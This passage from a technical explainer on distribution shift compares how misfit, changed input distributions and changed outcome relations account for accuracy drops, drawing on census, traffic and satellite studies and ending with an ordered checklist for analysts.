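Misfit alone cannot make the middle term nonzero. If the distribution of Y given the inputs is the same in both environments, R_P and R_Q are equal at every x, however bad the model. A real change can affect the decomposition very differently depending on the model. The next table shows results for models from the coolest city applied to the second one. In the last two rows, the second city has really changed and now follows the straight line 0.25 + X.

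| Model and second city | Shifted inputs, P to S | Changed outcome | Shifted inputs, S to Q | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 0.25 + X, no change | 0.037 | 0 | 0.713 | 0.750 |
| Line 0.25 + X, real change | 0.037 | −0.162 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Curve X + 0.5X², real change | 0 | 0.162 | 0.713 | 0.875 |

The same change lowers the line's loss and raises the curve's, so the middle term has opposite signs for the two models. The curve fits the first city exactly, so its whole increase in loss comes from the change. Yet the decomposition attributes about four fifths of that increase to shifted inputs, because the old and new relations differ most at temperatures that are rare in the first city. A clearly non-zero middle term is therefore good evidence of a real change if the weights are accurate, but a small one does not rule out a change.

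Cai and colleagues found a similar dependence on the model in satellite images. They compared networks trained on images from before 2013 and applied to images from 2016 and later. For an ordinary network, most of the drop in accuracy came from a shift in the distribution of its learned features. Another network used DANN, a method that trains the features to look alike in both periods. Most of its drop came from a change in the relation between the features and the label, and it was no more accurate overall than the ordinary network on the later images.

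### Census and traffic data

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied this decomposition to five datasets on income, moving house, health insurance, taxi rides and road accidents. It examined 169 pairs of a training and a target environment, mostly American states. The middle term accounted for over half of the drop in 87.2% of the pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points (the paper's introduction gives 80%). The table shows the seven pairs the paper studies more closely.

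| Outcome | Training and target data | Drop in accuracy, points | Share from changed outcome given inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $50,000 or more | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Recent change of address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi ride of over 30 minutes | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severe road accident | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
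| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 and 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income of $50,000 or more | Younger and older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

For the last pair, Liu and colleagues resampled Californians by age to create a shift in the inputs, and the decomposition correctly identified it. They suspect that changes in the outcome given the inputs are common in such tables because the tables omit important variables.

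All these percentages come from one kind of model, XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. A poor fit would not by itself create a middle term, so the broad conclusion does not depend on a perfect fit. The exact percentages are less certain, because another model could give a different split. They also depend on the classifier that supplies the weights. If those weights fail to match the inputs, the middle term includes some of the effect of shifted inputs.

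Relative regret, another measure in the same study, is much more sensitive to misfit. It is the percentage by which the training environment's model has a higher loss in the target environment than the best model of the same class fitted there. Liu and colleagues find low values between demographic groups in several popular benchmarks and conclude that the relation carries over well. A high value would be harder to interpret, because misfit alone can produce one. With squared error, the coolest city's line has a relative regret of 120% in the second city even though both cities follow the same curve. If the model class includes X², the relative regret is zero.

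To find where the relation differs, Liu and colleagues fit a model in each environment, weighted to the shared distribution, and look for inputs at which the predictions disagree. The weighting again protects against misfit in large samples. Between California and Puerto Rico, XGBoost and a neural network produced similar but not identical rules. Both flagged college-educated people who worked at least about 35 hours a week, but the age limits were 31 and 39, and only the XGBoost rule depended on occupation.

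Liu and colleagues suspected from the flagged occupations that language might matter, so they added English proficiency to the inputs. The drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but there was no significant improvement in South Dakota. Even in Puerto Rico, the result does not show that English proficiency causes higher income. About 89% of people in the Puerto Rican data earn less than $50,000, compared with 59% in California. A model that has learned in California to associate poor English with low income will predict low income more often in Puerto Rico, which improves its accuracy whatever the reason for the lower incomes. With English proficiency added, the model was only about 80% accurate there, while predicting low income for everyone would be about 89% accurate.

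A later version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023, revised in 2025), covers eight datasets and 172 pairs. It again finds that the most common shifts are changes in the outcome given the inputs. Among the 45 methods tested, those designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of model class affected performance more than the size or type of shift a robust method was designed for.

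### A cause that nobody recorded

A larger model class cannot make up for a missing cause, as the air-conditioning example shows. At a temperature of 2, average use is 2.8 in the city where 20% of households have air conditioning and 4 in the city where 50% do. If both cities contribute equally many cases at that temperature, the best single prediction is 3.4, which is off by 0.6 in each city. No function of temperature can do better, however complicated. Once the data include air conditioning, with A equal to 1 for households that have it and 0 for the rest, the rule X + AX² holds in both cities.

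Dharmakeerthi and colleagues prove a version of this for hidden confounders. In their linear model with normal variables, changing the variance of the hidden confounder can change the best predictor among all functions, not only the best linear one.

A missing cause makes the relation unstable only if the link between that cause and the recorded inputs varies between environments, as Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*. If half the households in every city have air conditioning, for example, the curve is the same everywhere.

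When the link does vary, a richer model can predict worse. Lin and colleagues show that a straight line beats the exact curve from the training environment when the nonlinear part of the relation is less than half as strong in the new environment. Suppose two cities both have the coolest city's climate, but half the households have air conditioning in the first and only 20% in the second. In the second city, the first city's curve has an excess risk of about 0.07 over the best possible predictor, compared with about 0.04 for the first city's line. A simple model's better performance in a new environment therefore does not prove that the relation is simple.

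### What the inputs reveal without outcomes

An analyst often has inputs from a new environment before any outcomes are available. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* examines what one can learn from them, using an example in which Y has an unrecorded cause C₁ and a recorded cause C₂:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}.$$

X does not cause Y but carries information about C₁. If both causes and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1, predicting from C₂ alone gives a risk of 2, and adding X lowers it to 1.5. If a new environment adds noise of variance v to X, the risk with X becomes 1.5 + 0.25v, so dropping X is better once v exceeds 2. This change can be detected from the inputs, because the variance of X rises while that of C₂ stays the same. Checking only the variance of X would not be enough, since extra variation in C₂ also raises it but leaves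 X just as useful.

The paper proposes learning such a rule from several training environments, then using the data from a new environment to decide which inputs to include. The improvement was small when the method was applied to census incomes. The paper also proves that no summary of the inputs is enough to make this decision when a shift in the missing cause and a shift in its substitute look the same but require different choices.

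Suppose the mean of C₁ rises by 2, which raises the mean of X by 2. The inputs would have exactly the same distribution if the instrument that records X started to read 2 too high instead. The predictor with X has a risk of 2.5 in both cases. The predictor without X has a risk of 6 in the first case and 2 in the second, so including X is much better in the first case but worse in the second. Only data on Y or knowledge of the instrument can show which case applies.

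Comparing the inputs alone can still help rule out misfit, because a poor fit cannot make the best predictors differ between two environments if all the causal inputs have the same joint distribution in both. If the inputs do differ, misfit may be responsible, but so may a change in the mechanism for Y, which does not affect the distribution of Y's causes.

### Whether causal predictors transfer better

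If causal relations are stable, models that use only causes should have an advantage in new environments. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they selected the features that influence the outcome, trained models in one domain and tested them in others. In every task, models that used all available features were more accurate than models that used only causal features, both in the original domain and in new domains.

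Nastl and Hardt also tried causal learning methods designed for new domains, but these did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features. Causal discovery algorithms either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better than those the researchers had selected themselves. The findings held when they allowed for mistakes in classifying features as causal.

Misfit could contribute to this result. In the transformer example, transformer temperature substitutes for the squared term that a straight line lacks. Averaged across the three cities, a linear model has a risk of 1.01 with outdoor temperature alone and 0.25 with both temperatures. A flexible model has a risk of 0.5 with outdoor temperature alone and 0.25 with both. Removing the misfit therefore shrinks the advantage of using both inputs from 0.76 to 0.25 but does not eliminate it. In real data, one could check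 whether the gap between causal and full models also narrows as the models become more flexible.

However, the result could arise without misfit. Extra features also help if they carry information about missing causes or the noise in Y, as long as those links stay mostly intact in the new domain. This seems the more likely main reason, because social and medical records omit many causes. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* also cites an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because their shifts do not disrupt the spurious relations it uses. Nastl and Hardt's result is strong evidence about prediction under the shifts in their data, but it does not show how well the models would predict if someone intervened on the non-causal features.

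### An order for the checks

An analyst who has outcomes from both environments can work from cheap checks to expensive ones.

1. Train a classifier to guess the environment from the causal inputs taken together. If a good classifier cannot beat chance on plenty of new cases, misfit is an unlikely explanation for a clear difference between the fits.
2. If the inputs differ, plot each coefficient along its range within each environment. A sloping plot shows that the coefficient depends on where the data lie, but not that this accounts for the whole difference. A flat plot does not rule out misfit.
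3. Refit the model in both environments at matched inputs. A difference that remains, beyond sampling error, rules out misfit as the whole explanation. If the difference disappears, there is no sign of a real change in the fitted quantity at those inputs, though other features of the relation may still have changed. If few cases overlap, the data cannot answer the question.
4. Repeat the comparison with a more flexible model, which can detect changes that leave the slope or average loss the same. In large samples, small errors in the flexible fit can also look like a change, so the size of the difference matters as well as its p-value.
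5. Add variables that might be missing causes and match the inputs again. If the difference disappears, the new variable may be the missing cause or only a substitute for it. If it remains, that variable alone does not explain the difference.
6. For any difference still left, look for evidence outside the data, such as a change in how one environment records the outcome. An experiment that sets the input at random in both environments can rule out a hidden cause that merely varies with the input, as asbestos exposure did with smoking in the port city. It cannot rule out one that alters the input's effect, as air conditioning does.
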